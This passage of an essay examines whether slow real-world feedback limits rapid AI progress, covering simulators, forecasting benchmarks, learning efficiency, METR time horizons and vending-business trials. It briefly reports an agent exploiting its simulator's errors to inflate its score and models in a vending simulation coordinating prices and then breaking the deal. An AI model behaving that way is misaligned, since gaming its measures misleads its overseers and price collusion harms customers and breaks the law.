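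These are worst cases, and in practice errors often matter less. A driver who has drifted slightly to the left sees it and steers back, so errors from a minute ago hardly matter. But this correction requires feedback, and somebody planning a ten-year drug programme gets little of it, so they have to rely on the simulation for most of that time. Because the lemma counts steps rather than years, a forecaster can also avoid accumulating errors by predicting a trial's result directly, which introduces one error instead of one for each simulated month.

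### Exploiting the simulator's mistakes

A learner that searches for the highest score in a simulator will tend to find plans that the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good in reality, and the simulator's scores for them have random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The plan with the best score will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With a million plans, the gap is nearly 5 points. More thinking makes this worse, because the learner tries more plans and finds larger errors.

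David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber saw this happen in *World Models* (2018), an early study of practice inside a learned simulator. Their agent had to dodge monsters' fireballs in a video game and was scored on how many time steps it survived. In one version of the simulator, the agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,086 steps there, but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the simulator less predictable, so that such tricks no longer worked reliably. After that change, the agent scored 918 in the simulator and 1,092 in the real game.

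Hafner and colleagues took precautions against the same problem. They trained the world model on ordinary play instead of a selection full of successes, which would have made it too optimistic. They also penalised the agent for straying far from what human players did, because the world model had seen few examples of other behaviour. This safeguard seems sensible, but it is a drawback for anyone hoping to go far beyond human ability, since recordings of people lack the actions needed to get there.

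### Can a laboratory tell whether it is improving?

Reed's first objection to simulation is that nobody in a closed data centre can tell whether the practice is working. This is largely a claim that such mistakes would go unnoticed. Reed imagines Claude 8 designing an algorithm meant to make Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. The only evidence that it works is Claude 9's score on a test of becoming president, and nobody knows whether that test measures anything. He credits the blogger Scott Alexander with the conclusion that real use must eventually replace tests. For example, the only way to find out whether a new model is better at running restaurants is to have it run some.

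Suppose that half of the restaurants run by the old model survive their first year, and the company wants to know whether the new model raises this to 60%. By the usual statistical standards, it needs nearly 400 restaurants for each model. If the new model raises survival to 75%, about 55 each are enough. All of them can open on the same day, so the company isn't left permanently without an answer, as Reed's example suggests. But it gets results only once a year, and until then it can't tell whether the simulator is misleading the model. A takeoff lasting less than a year allows at most one check on outcomes of this kind.

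Reed's evidence from SWE-bench also supports both sides. The human maintainers' verdicts exposed the automatic graders' mistakes, and a developer could use a sample of such verdicts to correct the graders. Transformer reports a more general version of the objection, that current models don't understand messy environments well enough to simulate them and won't until they have data from those environments. The problem is less circular than it sounds, because a modest amount of data gives a better simulator, which can show where more data would help most.

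Dreamer 4 offers some support for the reply that a little real data can correct a simulator. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all 2,541 hours of video but included the players' key presses for only 100 of those hours. This gave 85% of the benefit of including every action by one measure of image quality, and all of it by another. What the model learned about actions also carried over fairly well to two parts of the game for which it had no action data. However, its training video covered over 100 days of real play, including those parts of the game. The model learned how the world looked and moved from this large sample, and then learned which actions caused which effects from the small one.

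How much a small sample of real data can help correct a simulator generally depends on the simulator's error. If an epidemic simulator sets the infection rate too low, a few weeks of case counts will reveal it. But if it leaves out that frightened people stay at home, those early counts may not reveal the omission, because nobody is frightened yet.

### Preferences that people have not yet formed

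Reed's second objection is that customers have no preferences until they choose. He calls the point Hayekian but notes that Ludwig von Mises made it first. Hayek and Mises were both arguing that central planners could not do without markets.

Hayek is best known for arguing that knowledge is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows something about local conditions that no planner does. That is a problem of collecting data, and an AI company whose chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people can collect a great deal. Reed needs the stronger claim that the preferences don't exist yet. That is probably true of preferences for some new products. But firms that study their customers presumably do better than firms that guess, which they couldn't if nothing about people's future choices could be known in advance.

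Researchers have begun to measure how well language models can stand in for people. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues reported on Centaur, a language model they had trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models did. The same year, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues got poorer results from "digital twins" of real Americans, which they built using extensive data about each person. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and their human counterparts' averaged about 0.2. The twins' answers also varied less than people's did, and adding the personal data did not noticeably improve predictions of the average answer, which is what a company planning a product most needs.

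Even tests on real people can fail to predict how a market will react. In 1985 Coca-Cola changed its recipe after nearly 200,000 taste tests, in which people preferred the new drink. But many customers were attached to the old one, which a blind taste test could not reveal, and the public reaction was furious. The company brought the old recipe back in less than three months. The case is good evidence for Reed's view that only the market could supply the answer. But the answer came quickly, so an AI company that had to learn this way would not necessarily have to wait years.

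### Training on questions that have been answered

Records of the past avoid the problem of a faulty simulator, since the outcomes really happened. Forecasting is a useful test of what a learner can gain from these records, because each question has a definite answer that becomes known only later, and researchers can compare AI with skilled people.

Training works much like other reinforcement learning. The model receives a question whose answer is now known, along with material from before it was known, and gives a probability for each possible outcome. A common measure of these forecasts is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each probability and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance does best on average by saying 70%. In *Future-as-Label* (2026),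 which uses a related score, the model makes four attempts at each question. The training algorithm then makes the attempts that scored better than the average of the four more likely in future.

This can work with surprisingly few outcomes. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model trained in this way was more accurate than the leading reasoning models of the time on 1,265 questions from Polymarket, a site for betting on real events. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only 1,028 Polymarket events. They used each event at several dates before its result, so that the model could practise updating its forecast as news came in. At each date, the model had to search for articles itself in a collection that ended on that date.

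Training improved the model's Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626. Before training, the model had done little better than if it had given every outcome the same probability, which would have scored 0.771. The outcome it rated most likely was correct on 41.6% of questions before training and 50.5% after. Ye and colleagues swapped the evidence gathered by the versions from before and after training, and found that training had improved both the search for evidence and the probabilities the model drew from it. These are real gains in something close to judgement, and the model made them without waiting for any outcomes.

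### When the answer has leaked

Most language models' training data includes news and commentary published after the past events they are tested on, so a high score may reflect memory. *Reading or Remembering* (2026) gives the example of statements by the US central bank in 2021. A model asked what they implied about inflation does not need to infer anything if its training data covers the price rises of 2022. If developers train on such questions, they reward the model for recalling the past, which does not help it predict the future.

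Leaks are hard to prevent. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways they happen, including questions that give away their own answers. Suppose a question written in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who gets it in 2025 and knows it has been settled can work out that she died, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published test had a flaw of this kind, and at least 10% in another.

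Search engines also leak information about later events, because they rank even old pages by what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for results from before December 2018, pages on the city's virology institute featured prominently. A developer's stated cutoff for a model's knowledge isn't entirely reliable either. GPT-4o's was October 2023, but when the researchers told the model that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month. It could have guessed the date from earlier reports, though. Training adds another difficulty, because the answer to one question can give away the answer to another. For example, training a model on who won an election also reveals who won the party's primary.

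Ye and colleagues avoided most of this by using only events that came after their model's release in July 2025. This limited their training questions to a seven-month period, so none could take years to settle. To practise on four-year outcomes with the same precaution, a developer would need a model whose training data ended at least four years ago. Many past four-year outcomes are available, but the training data of current models already covers most of them.

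### How well AI forecasts now

The cleanest comparisons use questions that nobody can answer yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute reported a human lead of 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and expected parity around November 2026.

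It came sooner, in July 2026, when the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from a company called Cassi AI. Half of the test is questions about data series such as share prices, which suit a machine that can look up many numbers. The other questions come from betting and forecasting sites and often concern unusual events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster on these questions.

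There are good reasons for caution about this result. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with people who stopped forecasting for the test two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness and plans a new round of human forecasts this autumn. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a different problem. Forecasters see the current market price when they answer market questions, and by 11 August none of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but both may owe much of their score on these questions to the market price they were shown.

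AI has also begun to win open competitions. In February, the forecasting site Metaculus (2026) still ranked its professional forecasters ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The world's best forecasters may not have entered, and the questions covered only about four months.

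It is less clear whether these systems have acquired judgement. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen says he thinks language models still have worse judgement than people, but make up for it with analysis. They do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For a question about Ethiopia, Preseen's system read official election results in Amharic. He now suspects that people often use judgement because they don't have time to work things out. If he is right, sceptics have overestimated how many decisions need judgement. But a forecaster receives a clearly worded question with a short list of answers, while a manager first has to notice that there is a decision to make and think of the options.

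### The choices nobody made

Archives, like recordings of people at work, show only the results of choices that somebody made. Good decisions depend on comparing those results with what the alternatives would have brought. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of a voter who wants to know whether electing Democrats harms the economy. A downturn that began before the election may have helped the Democrats win by making the Republicans unpopular. A forecaster could accurately predict both the Democratic victory and the bad economy, and still give the voter terrible advice by blaming the Democrats for the downturn.

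AI systems seem weaker at questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind top superforecasters.

Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, test models' forecasts directly in Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over centuries. They can copy a saved game, give one civilisation a different government or 500 extra pieces of gold, and play both versions to the end, so a model's forecasts for each version can be checked against what happened. Models that did well in the game also tended to do well on the real-world questions in ForecastBench, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.43 across 30 models.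 However, the game's civilisations follow fixed rules, unlike people, who would change their behaviour if they knew that somebody was predicting it.

Some past events can be studied as experiments because they sorted people by chance. During the Vietnam War, for example, the United States drafted young men by a lottery based on their birthdays. The economist Joshua Angrist later used the lottery to compare men who differed only by chance. He found that more than a decade after serving, white veterans were earning about 15% less than they would have otherwise. Anyone can now learn this from his article without waiting those years. Archives contain thousands of medical trials and many chance events like the lottery. An AI that could read all of them would learn much more about cause and effect than any person has, but only about things that somebody has tried.

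### Questions that take decades

The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking an AI forecaster how likely it was that Americans would have half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The forecaster answered 7% after five minutes of research. Its reasons were sensible, but nobody can score the answer for another 14 years.

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they look. In the Freeciv worlds, Lee and colleagues found that models' errors in predicting quantities such as the number of cities were 4.8 times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told Hindustan Times that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this properly. Long-range questions are also more likely to involve something new, for which past frequencies are a poor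 guide. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

A model trained only on old text could practise on long-range questions without having seen the answers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one trained on text written before 1931. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it rates a second world war as unlikely. Its developers gave it nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising the wording was to the model. Surprise rises steeply for events after 1930, peaks for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This test does not measure forecasting skill, but the same model could make forecasts for 1950, learn from the results, and go on to 1970, covering decades of outcomes in an afternoon.

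The archive contains few independent examples of such outcomes. Only four non-overlapping twenty-year periods fit between 1931 and today. Each period can supply any number of questions, but many of the answers have the same cause, such as a world war or the end of an empire.

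## Learning more from fewer outcomes

Four twenty-year periods are far too few examples for a system that learns as slowly as today's AI, but a much better learner might learn enough from them. People still need far less experience than AI systems to reach a given level of skill. According to Transformer, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more practice to train its cars. The teenager has also spent some seventeen years watching how things move and how people behave, so the 20 hours leave out most of the preparation.

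A more efficient learner needs fewer outcomes, but it waits just as long for each one. Suppose a manager needs 50 outcomes in sequence, and each arrives six months after the decision. The manager would need 25 years. A learner ten times as efficient would need five outcomes, which would take two and a half years. A learner fifty times as efficient would need one outcome, which would take six months. Further gains in efficiency would not save time unless the learner could do without outcomes altogether.

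### Three frames of a falling apple

In his essay *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that a good enough reasoner would need almost no data. The essay is mostly a story about a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours. The stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern of about four million bits. People work out that the pattern is a picture from a universe with different physics. A second picture arrives ten years later, and more follow. The third forces physicists to revise their theory of how the objects in the pictures move, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. The aliens who sent the pictures think far more slowly than the people do, and never suspect how much the people have learned from them.

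Yudkowsky concludes that people use only a tiny part of the information that reaches their senses. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It would be considering the theory as a hypothesis, though it might still prefer Newton's.

He accepts that there is a limit. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, so on average it can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Picking out one theory among a hundred million takes about 27 bits, the figure he uses in *Einstein's Arrogance*, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, so there seems to be more than enough data.

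But data can settle a choice between two theories only if the theories make different predictions about it. In probability theory, the rule for two theories A and B is

odds on A after the data = odds on A before × P(data if A is true) / P(data if B is true)

If the data are equally probable under both theories, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however clever the reasoner is. The falling apple comes close to this case. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, lists other explanations that fit the frames just as well, such as a camera on an accelerating spaceship or ground that pulls on everything with a constant force. The frames can't even show that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds, and the slightest breeze would move them further. Henry Cavendish measured such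 an attraction in the 1790s by building a balance with lead balls of about 160 kilograms and shielding it from draughts.

titotal's post includes pictures of an apple and some grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so a mind that inferred general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

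These objections refute a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. A mind that could list every simple law of physics might well include general relativity after seeing three frames, or even before seeing any. But good judgement requires choosing from that list, and the frames don't contain the information needed to do so.

*Einstein's Speed*, which Yudkowsky published a day earlier, gives a real example. Einstein had hardly any observations of gravity that Newton's theory could not explain, yet he found the right equations. Yudkowsky thinks he could do this because he had learned from other laws of physics what such laws tend to be like. For instance, Einstein thought that nobody in a closed room should be able to tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. This left him with far fewer theories to consider, so he needed much less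 new evidence.

Yudkowsky adds that Einstein used the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit only to check his answer, and never made a mistake that needed further evidence to correct. But in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift using an earlier version of the theory. They got 18 seconds of arc per century, while astronomers had observed about 43. Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. The observation was decades old, so the case still supports Yudkowsky's view that people can get more out of existing data, but it doesn't show that the best reasoners can do without being corrected by that data.

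Yudkowsky is more cautious about armchair reasoning than his apple example suggests. He warns that it looks more reliable than it is because people remember whoever reached the truth first on the least evidence. He advises against relying on it unless experiments are too expensive or dangerous.

Slow decisions have a further problem, which is luck. Suppose an AI wants to know which of 1,000 accounts of how a market works is correct. Each outcome is a success or a failure, and it matches the correct account's prediction only 60% of the time. The most information such an outcome can carry is

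1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

Identifying one account among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so even a perfect reasoner needs at least 340 outcomes to do it reliably. If the AI's knowledge of other markets had already narrowed the choice to eight, about 100 outcomes might be enough. A learner can therefore get by with fewer outcomes if it brings relevant knowledge from elsewhere, as Einstein did, but thinking longer about the same few noisy results cannot lower the minimum.

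### Decisions too noisy to improve

In some fields, even a great deal of experience may not help. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead the results of a decision lie. They compare this to weather forecasting, where computer simulations are much better than rules of thumb for the next few days but hardly better than the seasonal average for a day several months ahead. They think business and political strategy is often like forecasting months ahead, and doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with AI engineers and a human chief executive.

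As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, which use a nine-point scale. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7.0, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2. Those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to running a large company, boards would choose people from the top 0.1% of scores.

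This is weak evidence. The same figures show that chief executives of larger companies score higher, averaging 5.8 in the smallest group of firms and 6.7 in the largest, as one would expect if intelligence helps. Boards also choose among people who differ in ambition, experience and contacts, so the averages don't show what extra intelligence alone would add. And small differences between people are a poor guide to a system far outside the human range. One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan that gives it a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists.

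Their argument is often useful to sceptics of rapid takeoff, but it doesn't fit well with the experience bottleneck. A lack of experience doesn't hold AI back in tasks where experience teaches nobody anything, such as forecasting politics decades ahead. AI would also need good ten-year plans less, because its human competitors would be planning just as badly. That counts against premise 4, that a rapid takeoff needs slowly acquired judgement.

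The bottleneck matters most for decisions of intermediate difficulty. Barak and Edelman cite Tetlock's advice that forecasters concentrate on a "Goldilocks zone" between questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer. Opening a factory or choosing a drug to develop probably belongs there, because the results take years but are regular enough that experienced people do better than beginners.

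### Transferring skills or ways of learning

Reed and Davidson agree that trained AI models are bad at applying what they learned on one kind of task to another. A network that has mastered chess, for example, is no use at Go. Reed concludes that AI will have to practise most kinds of work to do them well, but Davidson argues that methods of learning transfer even if skills don't.

Reed illustrates his view with Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude, Anthropic's language model, can write persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it. Reed blames its training, which he says rewarded advice that looked good instead of strategies that won. He also guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing the material AI needed to learn to program. He thinks AI companies face a similar lack of existing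 material for most other work.

Greater sample efficiency can't make up for missing records, and Reed also doubts that efficiency has improved much. He cites the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most of the gains in performance at a given amount of computing power to better data rather than better algorithms. Davidson partly agrees, writing in his article for Forethought that it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from their training data. He estimates that they train on 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever takes in.

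Davidson bases his case for a breakthrough on how widely learning methods have worked. The algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both Go and chess. Engineers designed the Transformer for text, but it also worked for images, sound and controlling robots. The human brain evolved on the savanna, under no pressure to do mathematics, yet some people can learn string theory. Davidson thinks AI companies will do better than evolution because they can deliberately test whether a learning method transfers to new tasks. Automated researchers would develop a method on some digital tasks and then try it on very different ones, such as an online role-playing game or a government's outdated computer system. They would revise the method until it transferred, and use a few real jobs as a further check.

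He isn't sure that better training from scratch will make models as efficient as people. He has more hope for learning within the context window, the material a model can see while it works, especially if models can store what they learn there as internal "thoughts" instead of words. AI could also generate extra practice from a few real examples, or search for a completely different design. He expects some combination of these to match or exceed human efficiency.

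AlphaZero and the Transformer are good evidence that one method can work in many fields, but neither shows that such a method can learn from a handful of outcomes, because both still needed plenty of data in each field. AlphaZero learned Go from scratch by playing many millions of games. When Google researchers applied the Transformer to images in 2020, it did worse than older designs until they trained it on at least 14 million pictures.

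The human brain is Davidson's only example of a learner that is both general and efficient. It may be less general than it looks, because people have mostly invented jobs that people can learn. Matching its efficiency also wouldn't remove the bottleneck. Doctors and managers need years of practice where feedback is slow, and an AI that learned only as efficiently as they do would need about as many outcomes. It could save time by collecting those outcomes in parallel, as in Davidson's plan to record 1,000 workers in each job, but not by learning more from each one.

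Reed also appeals to evolution, which he says could compare learning methods on a varied set of real problems that automated researchers would lack. Evolution did test brains on real problems, but none resembled string theory, which humans can still learn. So a learning method apparently doesn't need to be tested in a field before it can work there.

Reed's objection is less convincing because developers can give digital tasks the features that make real decisions hard to learn from, such as late, sparse and misleading results. They could withhold scores until long after each attempt, make some of them wrong, and allow the learner only ten scores. Methods that still learned well would be promising candidates for fields where results take years, and developers could select them without waiting that long.

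Such tests would not supply facts about a particular industry or profession, so Reed's point about missing records still holds. Davidson accepts it, since he expects AI to collect data on real jobs after the software intelligence explosion. They disagree about how much real data AI will need, and whether it can become a superb learner before collecting it. No experiment has settled this, because nobody has built a learner like the one Davidson describes. Reed also doubts that automated researchers would quickly work out how to build one, telling Transformer that new paradigms are "precisely the kind of thing" they will be less good at.

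### One score after a million tokens

AI models learn inefficiently from long tasks because current training methods get so little information from each attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated how little in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it is trained to predict text, each prediction is checked against the actual next token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information. Later in training, when the model can predict most of the text, each token still provides about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write over 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a score of pass or fail, which carries at most one bit. Ord guesses that an attempt takes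 more than a million tokens on the longest software tasks that models can do about half the time. The model would then get roughly a millionth as much information from the same amount of computing as it does when learning to predict text.

Even one bit is the maximum. If a model passes with probability *p*, the average information in its score is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This reaches one bit when *p* is a half and falls towards zero when the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. Barak and Edelman explain why models tend to fail long tasks almost every time. If each step carries some chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of finishing the task falls exponentially with the number of steps. The table assumes a 10% chance of a fatal mistake at each step.

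| Steps in the task | Chance of success | Attempts needed per success | Bits in each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 38,000 | 0.0004 |

Chess programs avoid much of this problem because they can return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company can't do with a price it set last March.

Ord suspects that scarce information makes reinforcement learning deep but narrow. At the AI company DeepMind, training a network on one Atari video game usually made it harder for that network to learn another. By contrast, predicting text taught models about thousands of subjects that their developers had not been thinking about. He therefore expects models to surprise their developers less often with abilities nobody trained them for.

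Ord notes that the calculation sets only an upper limit on learning, and that models may fall short of it by different amounts in the two kinds of training. Partial marks would provide more than one bit, and learning whether a plan worked may be far more useful than learning the wording of a hasty internet comment. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that a gain that takes 100 times as much computing when the model is in use typically takes 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind such estimates are thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

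Ord's figures measure computing rather than elapsed time. The difference matters for the experience bottleneck because copies of an AI can make their attempts in parallel. Learning one bit per month, which Steve Newman (quoted by Ord) calls a slow way to make progress, is slow only if attempts are few or each depends on the last.

An attempt can also teach more than its final score. The owner of a failed restaurant, for example, has heard customers' complaints and seen takings drop after a price rise. An AI that tried to predict what would happen at each stage could also learn long before the final result. Davidson suggests rewarding the intermediate steps of a task, which he thinks could bring a large one-off increase in feedback. But somebody has to know which steps deserve the reward, and in fields where results come slowly, this is part of what the learner is trying to find out. The restaurant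 owner, for instance, could easily blame her prices for a fall in takings that was really caused by a new bypass.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI that could transform the world. One of her main uncertainties was the "horizon length", roughly how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better. Her estimates of it ranged from about a second to years, and the computing required rose in proportion. Developers have since got surprisingly far with short horizons, by training models to predict the next token and then to do tasks that a computer can score soon after the model finishes.

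### From short tasks to long ones

Researchers can measure how far the resulting skills extend to longer work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives them over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled people to do most of these tasks and records how long they take. METR then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though it may finish much faster.

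These horizons have grown quickly. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending.

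Reliability has improved much less. Between the same two models, the length of task completed 80% of the time rose from about 49 to 70 minutes. If Opus 4.6's success rate falls with task length along the usual logistic curve, on a logarithmic scale of time, it completes tasks of about 18 minutes 90% of the time. METR thinks the task lengths that models can complete with high reliability probably follow a similar trend, but it would need many more test tasks to measure them well.

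METR can no longer measure the best models reliably. Its *February 2026 progress report* says that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of tasks, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 still had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there is little data on where its success rate would drop to half. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. That was still the page's latest logged update in early October. METR says it needs much longer tasks, and these take time to prepare. Timing a person on a one-month project takes a month, unless METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

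METR's tasks take a lot of work, but a computer can score them as soon as the work is finished. A software repair that takes sixteen hours has a much shorter feedback delay than a hiring decision that takes ten minutes. Even if measured reliably, longer time horizons on these tasks are therefore good evidence that AI can sustain a long piece of work, but much weaker evidence that it can learn from results that arrive years later.

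METR also warns against applying the figures to ordinary jobs. It compares models with a new employee or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, not with an experienced colleague. When people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks, the models did substantially worse. In other fields, METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizons are a hundred times shorter would be two years behind, assuming horizons grow about tenfold a year everywhere, even for work that nobody can score quickly.

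In mathematics, checking a solution is usually easier than finding one, so AI can generate many problems, keep the solutions that pass, and learn from them. Reasoning models solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. There is no similarly quick check for decisions about which products a company should drop, so AI cannot produce thousands of correct ones in the same way.

Mathematicians also have to make decisions that nobody can check quickly. In the early 1980s, Richard Hamilton developed an approach that might prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay points out that it was not obvious this would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof some twenty years later. Other mathematicians could check Perelman's proof line by line, but in 1982 they had no such test for whether Hamilton's approach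 was worth pursuing. An AI that is superb at proving theorems may have had very little practice at judging which approaches are worth pursuing.

### Running a shop for a year

Running a business takes sustained work and involves decisions that have no single correct answer. Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine business for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the model has to order stock, set prices, negotiate with suppliers and pay daily fees. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model's score is an average over five simulated years.

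The simulated year tests whether a model can keep pursuing sensible plans over a very long series of actions. But most of its feedback is quick. A price rise, for example, affects sales within a few simulated days. A model that does well may have brought good business judgement from its training or learned fast within the year, and the final balance doesn't show which.

Real shops have been harder for AI agents to run than simulated ones. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money over about a month, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Futurism describes a later trial at a newspaper's offices, where one AI agent ran a kiosk and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and went broke after buying, among other things,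 a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Claude Opus 4.6 later beat its rivals from OpenAI and Google in the simulated business. It was newer than the models that ran the shops, so these results don't show how much of the difference came from real customers.

Newer trials have taken place in real shops too. According to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, an AI agent called Mona has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, or a few thousand dollars. It also closed deals with other businesses and accepted a loss on one event for publicity. The sales figure doesn't show whether Mona made a profit, and it could take a long time to find out whether the publicity was worth the loss.

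Newer models don't always do better, even in the simulation. Andon Labs reported in *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Claude Fable 5 also did poorly, according to Distill Intelligence. These results seem to support Reed, since a model's general ability should carry over to business if transfer is good, but a lower balance isn't necessarily a sign of worse judgement. Andon Labs also found Opus 4.8 better aligned than several earlier Claude models, meaning that it behaved more as people want, and a model that refuses to deceive its suppliers may earn less.

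*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports on the latest version of the test, in which three models ran competing machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models had begun to coordinate their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it. Price-fixing is illegal in the United States, but investigators can take years to uncover it, and the simulation covers only twelve months.

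## Judgement in AI research itself

An AI that runs a shop badly might still be excellent at AI research. This possibility is the main reply to premise 4, the claim that a rapid takeoff needs slowly acquired judgement. A software intelligence explosion would happen inside data centres, where the work is writing code, training models and measuring results. A system good at this could build a better successor without understanding medicine, business or politics. Its successors could learn those fields later, perhaps much faster than any system could today.

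Davidson describes a sequence of this kind in his article for Forethought. AI companies scale up their current methods until they reach what he calls AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. From then on, AI gets better at AI research very quickly, while its abilities in distant parts of the economy may grow much more slowly. He adds that AI companies have full access to the work they want to automate. When a model designs poor experiments, its developers can study what went wrong, write better demonstrations, and try the next version on the same job. Reed's objection that nobody in a closed data centre can tell whether practice is working is therefore much weaker for AI research than for running restaurants.

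The reply depends on how quickly AI researchers find out whether their decisions were good, and on whether AI can learn judgement from those results.

### From ten minutes to two months

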